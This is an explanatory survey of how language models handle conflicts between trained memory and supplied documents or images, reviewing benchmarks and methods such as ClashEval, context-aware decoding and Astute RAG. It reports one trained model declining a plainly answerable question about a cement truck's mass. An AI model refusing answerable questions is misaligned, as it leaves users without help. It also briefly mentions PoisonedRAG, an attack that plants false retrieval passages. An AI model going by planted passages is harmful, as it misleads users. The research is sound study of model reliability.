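# When a model's priors override the evidence in its context

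## Two sources of an answer, and two ways to go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its answer to a question can come from two sources. The first is what it learned from an enormous amount of text during training, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The second is whatever the user, or the software around the model, supplies with the question, such as a document, a photograph, a page of search results or an unsupported claim. Usually the two sources agree, or only one of them is relevant. Researchers call a disagreement between them a knowledge conflict. When one occurs, the model sometimes repeats what it learned in training and sometimes accepts what it has just been given, and either can be a mistake.

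### Memory and context

A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. During training, it predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" affects the model only by making "Warsaw" more likely to follow words such as "The capital of Poland is".

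Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed such traces forming. They resumed training partly trained copies of OLMo, a language model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, and mixed in passages about invented subjects, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. At each step they measured the probability the model assigned to the missing words in test sentences about those subjects. The probability jumped whenever the model trained on a relevant passage, then fell as it trained on other text. A fact lasts if the gains from repeated encounters exceed the losses from forgetting. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason models retain rarely mentioned facts so poorly.

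The knowledge a model stores in its weights during training is called parametric memory, after "parameters", another word for weights. It doesn't change once training ends. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training text predates that match still holds the old answer. A model's prior is the answer or expectation that its parametric memory supplies before it takes any evidence into account.

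The context is everything the model receives when it answers. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), counts user prompts, earlier turns of the conversation and retrieved documents as context. Developers' instructions, images and tool outputs belong there too. Context doesn't change the weights, but it shifts the probabilities they produce for as long as it is present. Memory contributes to every answer, even one copied straight from a page, because the model needs it to read the page.

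Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fills the context automatically. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and computed a vector for each, a list of numbers that represents its content. Their system turns a question into a vector too, fetches the handful of passages whose vectors match it best, joins each passage to the question and combines the resulting predictions. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model they compared, which was far larger but had no supporting passages, scored 36.6%. An operator can update the system without retraining by swapping in a newer Wikipedia. The system can still answer from the model's memory, and it got 11.8% of questions right when none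 of the fetched passages contained the right answer.

A vision-language model, or VLM, accepts images as well as text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a language model and a link between them. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for one example, Gemma 3, a family of openly available models from Google DeepMind. The Gemma 3 encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 square patches and computes a vector for each. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces these to 256, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. The 256 vectors are then converted to the format that the language model uses for words and added to the prompt alongside the question.

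A picture is thus one more piece of context for a language model that has already learned what chickens and flags normally look like. But a wrong answer about a picture may have nothing to do with this prior, because the image encoder can lose detail before the language model receives it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that small objects may disappear when the encoder handles high-resolution or non-square images.

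### "The capital of Poland is London"

Suppose a prompt begins with the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for the capital of Poland. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts on this pattern by pairing countries with the wrong capitals. They remark that the false sentence makes the task ambiguous. The right answer depends on the user's purpose. Someone filling in a visa form wants Warsaw. A teacher who wants a summary of a pupil's essay containing that sentence needs London, because Warsaw would misreport the essay. A novelist whose story puts the Polish government in London wants the next line to keep it there.

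Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, build on this observation by requiring anyone who grades a model to state what counts as true for the task, how much of that the model can see, and which source prevails when sources disagree (the conflict policy). In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well mark the reply wrong, while a researcher in general question answering might mark it right, because they have different conflict policies that they may never have written down.

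### Four cases

Most experiments assume that the asker wants the factually correct answer. Under that assumption, the context and the model's memory are each either right or wrong.

| | Memory right | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Context right** | Both sources support the true answer, and there is no conflict. | Only the context is right. Keeping the remembered answer is *prior bias*. |
| **Context wrong** | Only memory is right. Adopting the context's answer is *context bias*. | Neither source has the true answer. The best reply is an admission of doubt, or a further search. |

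Answering "London" to the visa applicant is an example of context bias, while answering "Argentina" when the context includes a report of the 2026 final is an example of prior bias. The two sources may also disagree when both are wrong, in which case choosing either one gives a wrong answer.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, define the two errors as conditional probabilities:

- Prior bias = Pr(the answer given with the context is wrong, given that the context is right and the closed-book answer is wrong)
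- Context bias = Pr(the answer given with the context is wrong, given that the context is wrong and the closed-book answer is right)

The conditions after "given that" matter because each error can occur in only one cell of the table. A test with only false documents can't detect prior bias, which requires a true document. A model with a good memory can also get a perfect score on that test by ignoring every document, a complaint Wu and colleagues make about one-sided datasets. If a test has only true documents, a model can pass by copying whatever it reads, and the experimenter doesn't learn what it would do with a false one. A high score on either test therefore doesn't show that the model can judge when to trust a document.

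### Measuring a conflict

Whether a document conflicts with a model's memory depends on the model, so the experimenter first asks the question closed-book, with no document, and records the answer. The experimenter then asks the same question with a document attached, often one altered to support a different answer. *ClashEval* pairs each of its 1,294 questions with the true document and several falsified versions, which multiply figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, move dates by up to a century, or change names slightly or absurdly.

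One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, gave a closed-book answer of 20 mg, from memory alone, while the reference document gave 30 mg. When the model had the true document in its context, it answered 30 mg, so it showed no prior bias. It answered 45 mg when the document was falsified to say 45 mg, but returned to 20 mg when the document was falsified to say 300 mg. The 45 mg answer looks like context bias but doesn't meet the definition, because the closed-book answer was also wrong. The closed-book answer is needed to tell these cases apart.

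The closed-book step also guards against mistaking a model's missing knowledge for attention to its context. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some older and smaller models almost never gave the true author of a book when the context named someone else. Several of those models also named the right author 0% of the time when asked without the false statement, so they had no remembered answer for the context to override. All but the smallest models recalled at least 85% of national capitals, so those questions did test memory against context.

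The usual summary figure is the context-following rate, the share of conflicts in which the model gives the context's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. This rate does not measure accuracy. Suppose two models face 100 conflicts, with the context right in 50 and memory right in the other 50, and always give one of the two answers. One model follows the context in 45 of the cases where the context is right and in 5 of the cases where it is wrong, so it answers 90 questions correctly. The other chooses at random and answers about 50 correctly. Both have a context-following rate of about 50%.

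Some replies also match neither the model's memory nor the context. In the *ClashEval* cases where only memory was right, Llama-3, a small open model from Meta, gave such a reply 26% of the time. A low context-following rate therefore does not show that a model kept to its memory, and careful studies count replies from memory separately from replies that match neither source.

With images, the experimenter uses a pair, such as an ordinary photograph of a chicken and a copy edited to give it a third leg. The edited copy is a counterfactual image, and "two", the usual answer for chickens, is the canonical answer. The experimenter asks the model how many legs the chicken has in each picture. A correct answer about the original shows little, because the model could say "two" from memory alone. For the edited copy, "three" is correct, "two" suggests that the prior overrode the image, and "five"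 suggests that the model cannot count legs. HallusionBench, a 2024 test that Liu and colleagues discuss, makes the same distinction between strong priors that override visual evidence and failures of perception.

Nearly all these conflicts are artificial. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that conflicts with a model's memory were rare in the real evidence her group collected for checking claims, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject what they read. A context-following rate measures how a model behaves once a conflict has arisen, not how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

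### Other conflicts, and hallucination

Xu and colleagues distinguish the conflict between context and memory from two others. One of these is inter-context conflict, in which documents inside one context contradict each other, as when a search returns last year's price list next to this year's. It would affect even a model that had learned nothing about prices. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) presents 5,781 examples, some with outright misinformation and others with only differences of perspective or detail. The seven models in its experiments tended to favour whichever evidence came earlier.

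A model's memory can also be inconsistent. The model may name one founder of a company, then a different one when someone rewords the question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this intra-memory conflict mainly to contradictions in the training data. The conflict complicates the measurements above because a single closed-book reply may be only one of several answers that the weights can produce. An experimenter who treats that reply as the model's only prior may be wrong about which answer the context has to override.

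"Hallucination" is a wider term than any of these. Liu and colleagues trace it from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to its present use for almost any fluent falsehood. A prior that overrides the evidence is one of many causes of hallucination. In one of their examples, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The model had no document to contradict, so the error came from faulty memory.

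There is no agreement on what a model should do when its context conflicts with what it learned in training, and Xu and colleagues observe that the proposed remedies pursue contradictory goals. One view is that the model should follow the supplied evidence, because someone put it there for the model to use and it is often newer than the training data. A second is that the model should hold to what it knows well, since anyone can put a false statement in a context. A third favors neither source by default and weighs each by how often it is right. A fourth, for which *Task Matters* (2025) offers experimental support, is that the task determines which source should govern, and that a model should report when its sources disagree.

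## The view that the supplied evidence should win

Researchers who hold this view call answering from the supplied material faithfulness to context, and they treat it as separate from accuracy. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply this standard strictly in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*. In their example, a passage mentions only Bill Gates's birthplace, and the question is whether he founded Microsoft. Nearly any model could correctly answer yes from its training, but a faithful one should reply that it doesn't know, because the passage doesn't contain the answer.

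### Why the page should win

When a fact postdates a model's training, a model that disregards the supplied text is usually left to guess. For *When Facts Change* (2026), Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar collected 2,380 facts that changed during 2025, such as the baseball player Juan Soto's move to the New York Mets, and tested models whose training data nearly all ended before that year. Without a passage to read, seven models got between 4% and 12% right. With a short true passage, six models that reason step by step before answering got between 52% and 83% right.

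The problem is more acute with private documents, because no version of them was in the training data. A model that has learned that two months' notice is common may give that answer about a particular lease, even if the lease specifies three.

The argument is simplest for pictures. Someone who photographs a black banana and asks what colour it is wants to know about that banana, not about bananas in general.

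Finally, a reader can trace an answer to its source if it came from a supplied document, but not if it came from the model's weights. If the answer came from page 4, the reader can open page 4 and check it, and the page's owner can correct any error.

This view is still current. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) aims to base responses on the current context rather than "outdated or erroneous parametric knowledge". The wording implies that memory is the faulty source, an assumption critics dispute.

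### Asking for Bob's opinion

The easiest way to get a model to answer from the supplied passage is to ask for that in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues rewrote each prompt to present the passage as the words of a man called Bob, then asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that people can often answer a factual question from memory, but have to listen to Bob to know what he thinks. They also placed counterfactual demonstrations before the question. These are worked examples in which the passage contains a false fact and the sample answer repeats it.

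The test used Natural Questions passages in which another name replaced the true answer, and included only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. One passage said that a performer called Bosco, rather than Lady Gaga, headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. The memorisation ratio is the number of remembered answers divided by the total number of remembered and passage answers. For GPT-3.5, the ratio was 35.2% with a plain prompt. Presenting the passage as Bob's statement and adding an instruction to read the text cut it to 9.1%, and adding counterfactual demonstrations cut it to 3.0%.

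Ordinary demonstrations, with true passages, instead raised the plain prompt's ratio to 53.3%. A model can answer those examples from memory, so they may well have encouraged it to skip the passage. The successful prompts did no visible harm when memory and passage agreed. About 92% of replies contained the right answer with the plain prompt, and about 93% did with the full treatment.

### Subtracting the prior

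Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence*. Unlike prompting, which changes what the model reads, this method changes how the software chooses each token after the model has read the prompt. In their motivating example, they gave LLaMA, an early Meta model, a document listing Argentina's World Cup victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but it still answered "Two" when asked how many the country had won.

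At every step the software runs the model twice, once with the document and once with the question alone. The second run supplies the prior. Dividing the first probability by the second shows how much the document raised each candidate token y. The method multiplies the with-document probability by this ratio, raised to a power α that the user sets:

new p(y) ∝ p_with(y) × [p_with(y) / p_without(y)]^α = p_with(y)^(1+α) / p_without(y)^α

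The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives the document's influence more weight. (The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between document and token, which is where Shi and colleagues got the formula.)

Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.8 without the document and 0.6 with it, and gives "three" 0.2 without it and 0.4 with it. The document moves the model towards "three", but not far enough to change its answer. With α = 1, the calculation is as follows.

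| Candidate | Without document | With document | With² ÷ without | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" (old answer) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 ÷ 0.8 = 0.45 | 36% |
| "three" (new answer) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.80 | 64% |

Reading the document changed the odds of "three" against "two" from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 8/3. Context-aware decoding with α = 1 applies that factor a second time, which makes the odds 16:9. With α = 0.5, it applies only the square root of the factor, which gives "three" a probability of 52%.

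The gains in 2023 were large. NQ-Swap is a set of questions whose passages have a substituted answer. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with α = 1. Its score rose from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap, which asks for well-known proverbs with the wrong ending, such as a version of "Better late than never" that ends in "early". With α = 0.5, its news summaries scored 87.8 on an automatic measure of agreement with the articles, up from 76.8.

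But the method did much less for FLAN-T5, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Its larger version scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap with ordinary decoding and 77.1% with the contrast. Most of the improvement came from models that were bad at using documents without it.

### The same subtraction for pictures

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, carried the idea over to images. Here the two runs use the original picture and a copy covered in random noise:

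new p(y) ∝ p_clear(y)^(1+α) / p_noisy(y)^α

The model's prediction from the noisy copy serves as an estimate of its prior. When Leng and colleagues added more and more noise to a picture of a black banana, the probability of "black" fell and the model began to favour "yellow" and "green". Dividing by the noisy prediction should therefore remove what the model would have predicted for any banana.

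Division can also give a large boost to nonsense tokens that are very improbable with the clear picture but even more improbable with the noisy one. So the method first discards every token whose probability, given the clear picture, is less than a tenth of the most probable token's.

The method raised accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points across three models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object appears in a photograph.

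That result has not held up well. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found explanations for it other than greater use of the image. Noisy images make the model answer "No" more often, so dividing by the noisy prediction pushes every answer towards "Yes". On one part of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" too rarely, and the push raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a part where it already answered "Yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains comparable to those from contrastive decoding.

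The other explanation is the rule that discards weak candidates. Leng and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, in which a model that gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8% will wrongly say "Yes" about one time in eleven. The rule discards any answer less than a tenth as likely as the top one, so it removes "Yes" here and prevents the error without any subtraction. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain under sampling to this rule. Their criticism doesn't affect the banana demonstration, but POPE is poor evidence that the subtraction makes a model rely on the image.

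### Training a model to follow the evidence

Unlike prompting and decoding methods, *Context-DPO* (2024) changes the model's weights. It trains on pairs of answers to questions about altered passages. In each pair, one answer follows the passage and is false, while the other, which the paper labels "stubborn", is true. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some of its synthetic passages contradict common sense, so that the model can't earn the reward by answering from memory.

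Rewarding right answers isn't enough to make a model use the evidence in a picture, because it can reach a right answer from its priors. *Evidence-RL* (2026) gives the example of two attempts at a counting question that both arrive at "4", so a reward for correctness alone would score them the same. In one, the model assumes that a sedan has two wheels at the front and two at the back. In the other, it sees that the vehicle in the picture has one wheel in front, two behind and a spare.

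*Evidence-RL* separates them by testing how much each answer depends on the relevant object in the picture. For each sampled answer, the software masks the region containing the object by replacing its vectors with the average of neighbouring ones, and records how far the log-probability of the answer drops. It then does the same to other regions of similar size. If masking the object lowers the log-probability much more than masking the other regions does, the answer gets a high evidence margin, m, on a scale from −1 to 1. The reward is roughly the correctness score multiplied by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as m increases. In the wheel example, the attempt that inspected the picture received 0.78 and the one that didn't received 0.11.

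The method didn't lower any of the four base models' scores on any of the nine tests. The test closest to this report's subject is FREAK, whose images include glasses with one arm and a rolling pin with one handle. On FREAK, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 10.0% to 23.1%. Training on the same data with a reward for correctness alone reached 18.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without the evidence term. The term made a bigger difference to the average over all nine tests, raising it from 61.2% to 73.8%. None of the four trained models got more than a third of FREAK right.

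Training a model to rely on the supplied evidence can stop it from answering questions it would otherwise get right. Some questions in a science test come with a blank placeholder image, and one of them asks whether the mass of a cement truck is 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model picks 20 tons. The model trained with *Evidence-RL* replies that it cannot determine the answer from the image, and is marked wrong. The paper defends this as what the reward was meant to produce, though a user who asked the question would probably want an answer.

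### When the page is wrong

The main objection is that these methods favour the document even when it is wrong. If the model in the worked example correctly remembers "Warsaw" and the document wrongly says "London", ordinary decoding gives "Warsaw" a probability of 60%, but decoding with α = 1 gives "London" 64%. The formula measures how much the document changed the prediction, not whether the change was an improvement. Training has the same defect by design, since each pair in *Context-DPO* rewards a false answer and penalises the true one.

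*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four open models. The researchers first established which facts each model knew, then gave it a true or a false page. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers under ordinary decoding and under context-aware decoding (CAD) with α = 1.

| Model | Only the page right: ordinary | Only the page right: CAD | Only memory right: ordinary | Only memory right: CAD |
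|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 | 21.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 | 70.5 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 25.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 | 66.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The last two columns support the objection, though the contrast could do little further damage. All four models gave Paris as the capital of France without a page, but under ordinary decoding they already answered Lyon when given a page that named it.

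The results in the first two columns are more damaging to the method because they cover the cases it was built for. It was designed for models that neglected their documents, but these models already followed a true page most of the time, and amplifying the page's influence pushed them too far. Llama3-8B kept writing after the answer, copying sentences from the page. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon, writing "Greenland" for "Greenland shark". Exact-match scoring makes these errors look like a lack of knowledge when they are partly errors of form, but "Alexander" is still a useless reply to a question about Alexander Fleming.

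The quality of the search matters too. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested a contrast based on the single best-ranked document. This method beat most earlier decoding methods when the retrieved material was good, but its performance dropped markedly as the material got worse.

False passages can mislead models even without special decoding. When Wallat and colleagues gave their six reasoning models a false passage about a stable fact, such as a birthplace, the models adopted its answer between 58% and 94% of the time. The models often hadn't known the fact, so not all of these cases show a passage overriding correct knowledge. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) proposes a cleaner test that uses only questions the model answers correctly without retrieval.

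### Leaving the checking to the retriever

Defenders can reply that the retriever, or a filter attached to it, is responsible for keeping bad documents out, while the model is responsible for reporting what the documents support. Zhou and colleagues make this division explicit. They assume a reliable context and point out that reliability depends on factors such as the trustworthiness and timeliness of the source, which are hard to judge from the passage alone. The division is also practical, because an operator can trace a wrong answer to the page that caused it.

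Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, report figures that put this reply to the test. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and added one false document, written by a language model, to the ten that came with each question. These are the scores for Llama3-8B:

| What the model received | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 18.9% |
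| True documents only | 49.9% |
| True documents and one false one | 19.3% |
| The same, after a separate model had excluded documents it rated unreliable | 38.6% |
| The same, with perfect reliability labels | 48.4% |

A single false page wiped out almost all the benefit of retrieval. The separate checker recovered a little under two-thirds of the loss, though the share varied widely across three models and three sets of questions, from about 30% to 99%. Recovery was nearly complete with perfect labels, which supports the defenders on one point, that the model can use the retrieved pages well if the checker labels them correctly.

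*ReliableRAG*'s own method, which checks individual claims instead of whole documents like the simple filter, reached 40.3% on the same test. With perfect reliability scores, it reached 53.4%. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from misjudging what is reliable.

Dividing the labour doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding what to believe, because the checker in *ReliableRAG* is also a language model. It rates each claim by asking whether the people and things in it exist, and then whether the stated relation between them is real. The paper's example is a claim that Albert Einstein was the first recipient, in 1921, of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein and the prize both exist, so a model can reject the claim only if it remembers something about the prize's history. What the model remembers still overrides the supplied text, but at an earlier step.

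A filter that relies on a second model's memory can't spot false passages about recent events. One of the false passages in Wallat and colleagues' data puts Juan Soto at the Chicago White Sox in 2025. Baseball players change teams, so a model trained before 2025 has no information that would make this less likely than the truth. The filter would need other cues, such as who published the page, when, and whether independent pages agree. A retriever can collect those, and a filter that relied on them would test the defenders' reply more fairly.

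## The view that a model should hold to what it knows well

Some argue that a model should keep an answer it knows well when a document disagrees. Documents can be false, satirical, out of date or planted, and a model that repeats them passes on errors it could have caught. The model's memory can serve as a defence alongside a filter, because it already contains much that contradicts false pages. Hardly anyone argues that memory should always override documents, so much of the dispute is about how to tell what a model knows well.

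### Glue and rocks

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, answers that a language model writes from search results, to everyone in the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that one of them recommended stirring an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Another recommended eating one to three rocks a day. A reporter confirmed that answer for Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* and traced it to The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

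According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the episode, practically nobody had ever asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious pages dealt with the question. The search found the joke because a maker of geological software had republished it. The glue answer came from a discussion forum. Both answers were faithful to their context in the sense the previous view requires.

Google's repairs included limits on satire and forum posts and better detection of nonsensical questions, all of which act before the model writes anything. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that the model had already learned enough to answer correctly. Google's post doesn't prove this, because it doesn't show what the model answered without search results, but it would be surprising if a model of that period had recommended eating rocks without them.

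Attackers can also plant false pages. Pham and Tran cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted passages per question.

### ClashEval

Wu and colleagues measured how often a model answers from memory when a document in its context is false. Their questions cover six domains: drug doses, Olympic records, figures in news stories from March 2024, and dates, personal names and places from Wikipedia.

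The falsified copies of each document are wrong to different degrees. A number gets ten false values, including close ones at 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value, and dates shift in steps of 20 years. Names and places get three false versions. "Bob Green" becomes the ordinary "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the absurd "Blob Lawnface", and Miami becomes Fort Lauderdale, "Marisole" or "Miameme".

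The table shows how six models from 2024 answered when exactly one source was right, as percentages of those cases. The remaining replies matched neither source.

| Model | Only memory right: kept it | Only memory right: took the document's answer | Only the document right: kept memory | Only the document right: took its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 5.1 | 88.1 |
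| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 7.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 4.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 4.1 | 79.3 |

These models rarely kept a wrong answer from memory when the context was correct, but when the context was wrong, most of them dropped a right answer more often than they kept it. Advocates of resistance can fairly say that the models could have resisted more. General ability didn't guarantee resistance, since GPT-4o was among the strongest models of its day and still did much worse here than Claude Sonnet.

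In the same experiment, a true document raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1% overall, and from 8.8% to 97.1% on the news questions. A model that held more firmly to its prior knowledge would risk losing these gains. Wu and colleagues warn that their documents contain far more errors than ordinary ones, so the table doesn't show how often models go wrong in daily use.

Each model was given one document at a time, whereas a real search usually returns several. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o took the false answer in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2% (the baseline varied slightly between runs). Claude Opus improved less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and it took the right answer from a true document only 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

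### Implausible values and weak priors

Two regularities in the results suggest that the models weren't simply copying. The first is that they adopted a value less often the further it was from the truth. One question asked who partnered the tennis player Whitney Jones in a 2007 doubles draw, and the correct answer was Sandy Gumulya. GPT-4o accepted "Sandra Gumulya" from an altered document, but when the document named "Sandy Bubbleyumya" it gave the correct name, which it had been unable to do without a document. This tendency protects users from absurd errors more than from plausible ones, such as a dose that is 50% too high.

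Second, models gave up weakly held priors more readily. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. For every ten percentage points of added confidence, the chance of adopting the document's answer fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the domain. A model 90% sure of its answer would therefore adopt the document's answer only 4 to 18 points less often than one that was 50% sure.

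They then tried to use this. Their software generates one answer with the document and one without, and keeps the one with the higher average probability. Answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities, so a better version compares each answer's percentile among answers produced the same way. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on cases where at least one source was right. Context bias fell by about two-thirds, while prior bias, which had been low, quadrupled.

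### Tests of newer models

Those figures date from 2024. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models released mostly in 2025. It asked them about news events from before each model's training cutoff, first with no passage and then with a passage supporting a planted false answer. The table includes only the questions each model answered correctly without a passage, and shows the percentage of planted answers the model adopted under each of three instructions.

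| Model | Use both sources and give the answer you believe | Check the passage, but treat it as the main source | Put your own knowledge first; the passage may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 | 82.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 | 89.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 | 70.4 | 12.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.9 | 82.3 | 13.8 |

Surprisingly, the middle column shows that an instruction to check the passage made every model more likely to accept a false one. One question asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra despite a passage naming Julian Castro, but switched to Castro when told to check the passage. The instruction tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient, relevant and consistent with itself, and a well-written falsehood can be all three. It also tells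 the model to base its answer mainly on the passage. In a separate comparison on later events, Lai and Huang found that an instruction to prefer the passage, without any checking, was enough on its own to make all five models adopt the passage's answer more often.

The last column is the best evidence for this view. Telling the models to put their own knowledge first reduced false answers in every case and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point. The instruction to check lowered that accuracy far more. GPT-5.1 fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mainly because it declined to answer. These results call for some caution because a Gemini model both wrote the passages and graded the replies, and each passage came alone, with no publisher or date that a model could weigh.

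GPT-5.1's 33.1% isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 60.8% in ClashEval because the questions and prompts differ. Lai and Huang's first instruction warned that the passage might be incorrect, while ClashEval's standard prompt simply told the model to use the passage.

The evidence for 2026 models is more limited, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. Pham and Tran repeated ClashEval with Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba. The model got 5% of its answers wrong when given true documents. When the documents were altered, it still answered 92% of the questions and got 89% of those answers wrong, though many were questions it couldn't have answered from memory either. Instructions still matter a great deal. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Gemini model that almost always followed its context did so only 11.8% of the time when asked for its own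 knowledge.

### Writing the memory down first

A model told to trust its memory still recalls what it knows while reading a document, and the document can influence what it recalls. Memory-first methods have the model recall what it can before it sees the document.

GenRead, which Wenhao Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model write a short background passage about the question from memory and then answer the question from that passage. The model uses no retrieved documents, so a false one cannot mislead it.

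Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, keep the documents and add the model's memory as one more witness:

1. Before showing the model any documents, the software asks it to write down what it reliably knows about the question. The model may decline. With a limit of one passage per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote nothing about 30% of the time.
2. The software puts this passage alongside the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and discards the irrelevant ones. It can repeat this step.
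3. The model proposes an answer for each group, then picks the most reliable, taking into account where the passages came from, how many agree and how thorough they are.

The comparison in the second step appears to produce most of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues added a passage from the model's memory to the other passages without this comparison, accuracy changed by at most two points in either direction across four models.

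They tested the full method, Astute RAG, on Google search results for about 1,000 questions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19.2% of questions. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of those cases. That is much more conflict than Augenstein found in real evidence for fact-checking. Astute RAG resolved about 80% of these conflicts correctly. Its overall accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval and 54.5% for no retrieval.

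Wang and colleagues also report that the method gives up nothing when retrieval is good. Pham and Tran found otherwise. They used ClashEval and a test of their own, GRACE, which supplies each question with facts from Wikidata, a public database, and then swaps only the fact that contains the answer. Their score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with "I don't know" counting as zero. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B:

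| Method | GRACE, true facts | GRACE, false fact | ClashEval, true document | ClashEval, altered document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | 70.5 | −63.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 57.8 | −32.5 |
| GenRead | 1.2 | −1.5 | −38.5 | −35.5 |

Astute RAG avoided much of the damage from false material but lost 27 to 30 points when the material was true. GenRead scored about the same either way because it doesn't use the document, so it missed nearly all the benefit of a true one. By these figures, Astute RAG beats plain reading only if fewer than about 60% of contexts are true.

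The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because Pham and Tran were promoting a rival method and had to rebuild Astute RAG from its published prompts, on a different model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. But any method that lets a model's fallible memory override a correct page is likely to cause some loss.

### When the remembered answer is out of date

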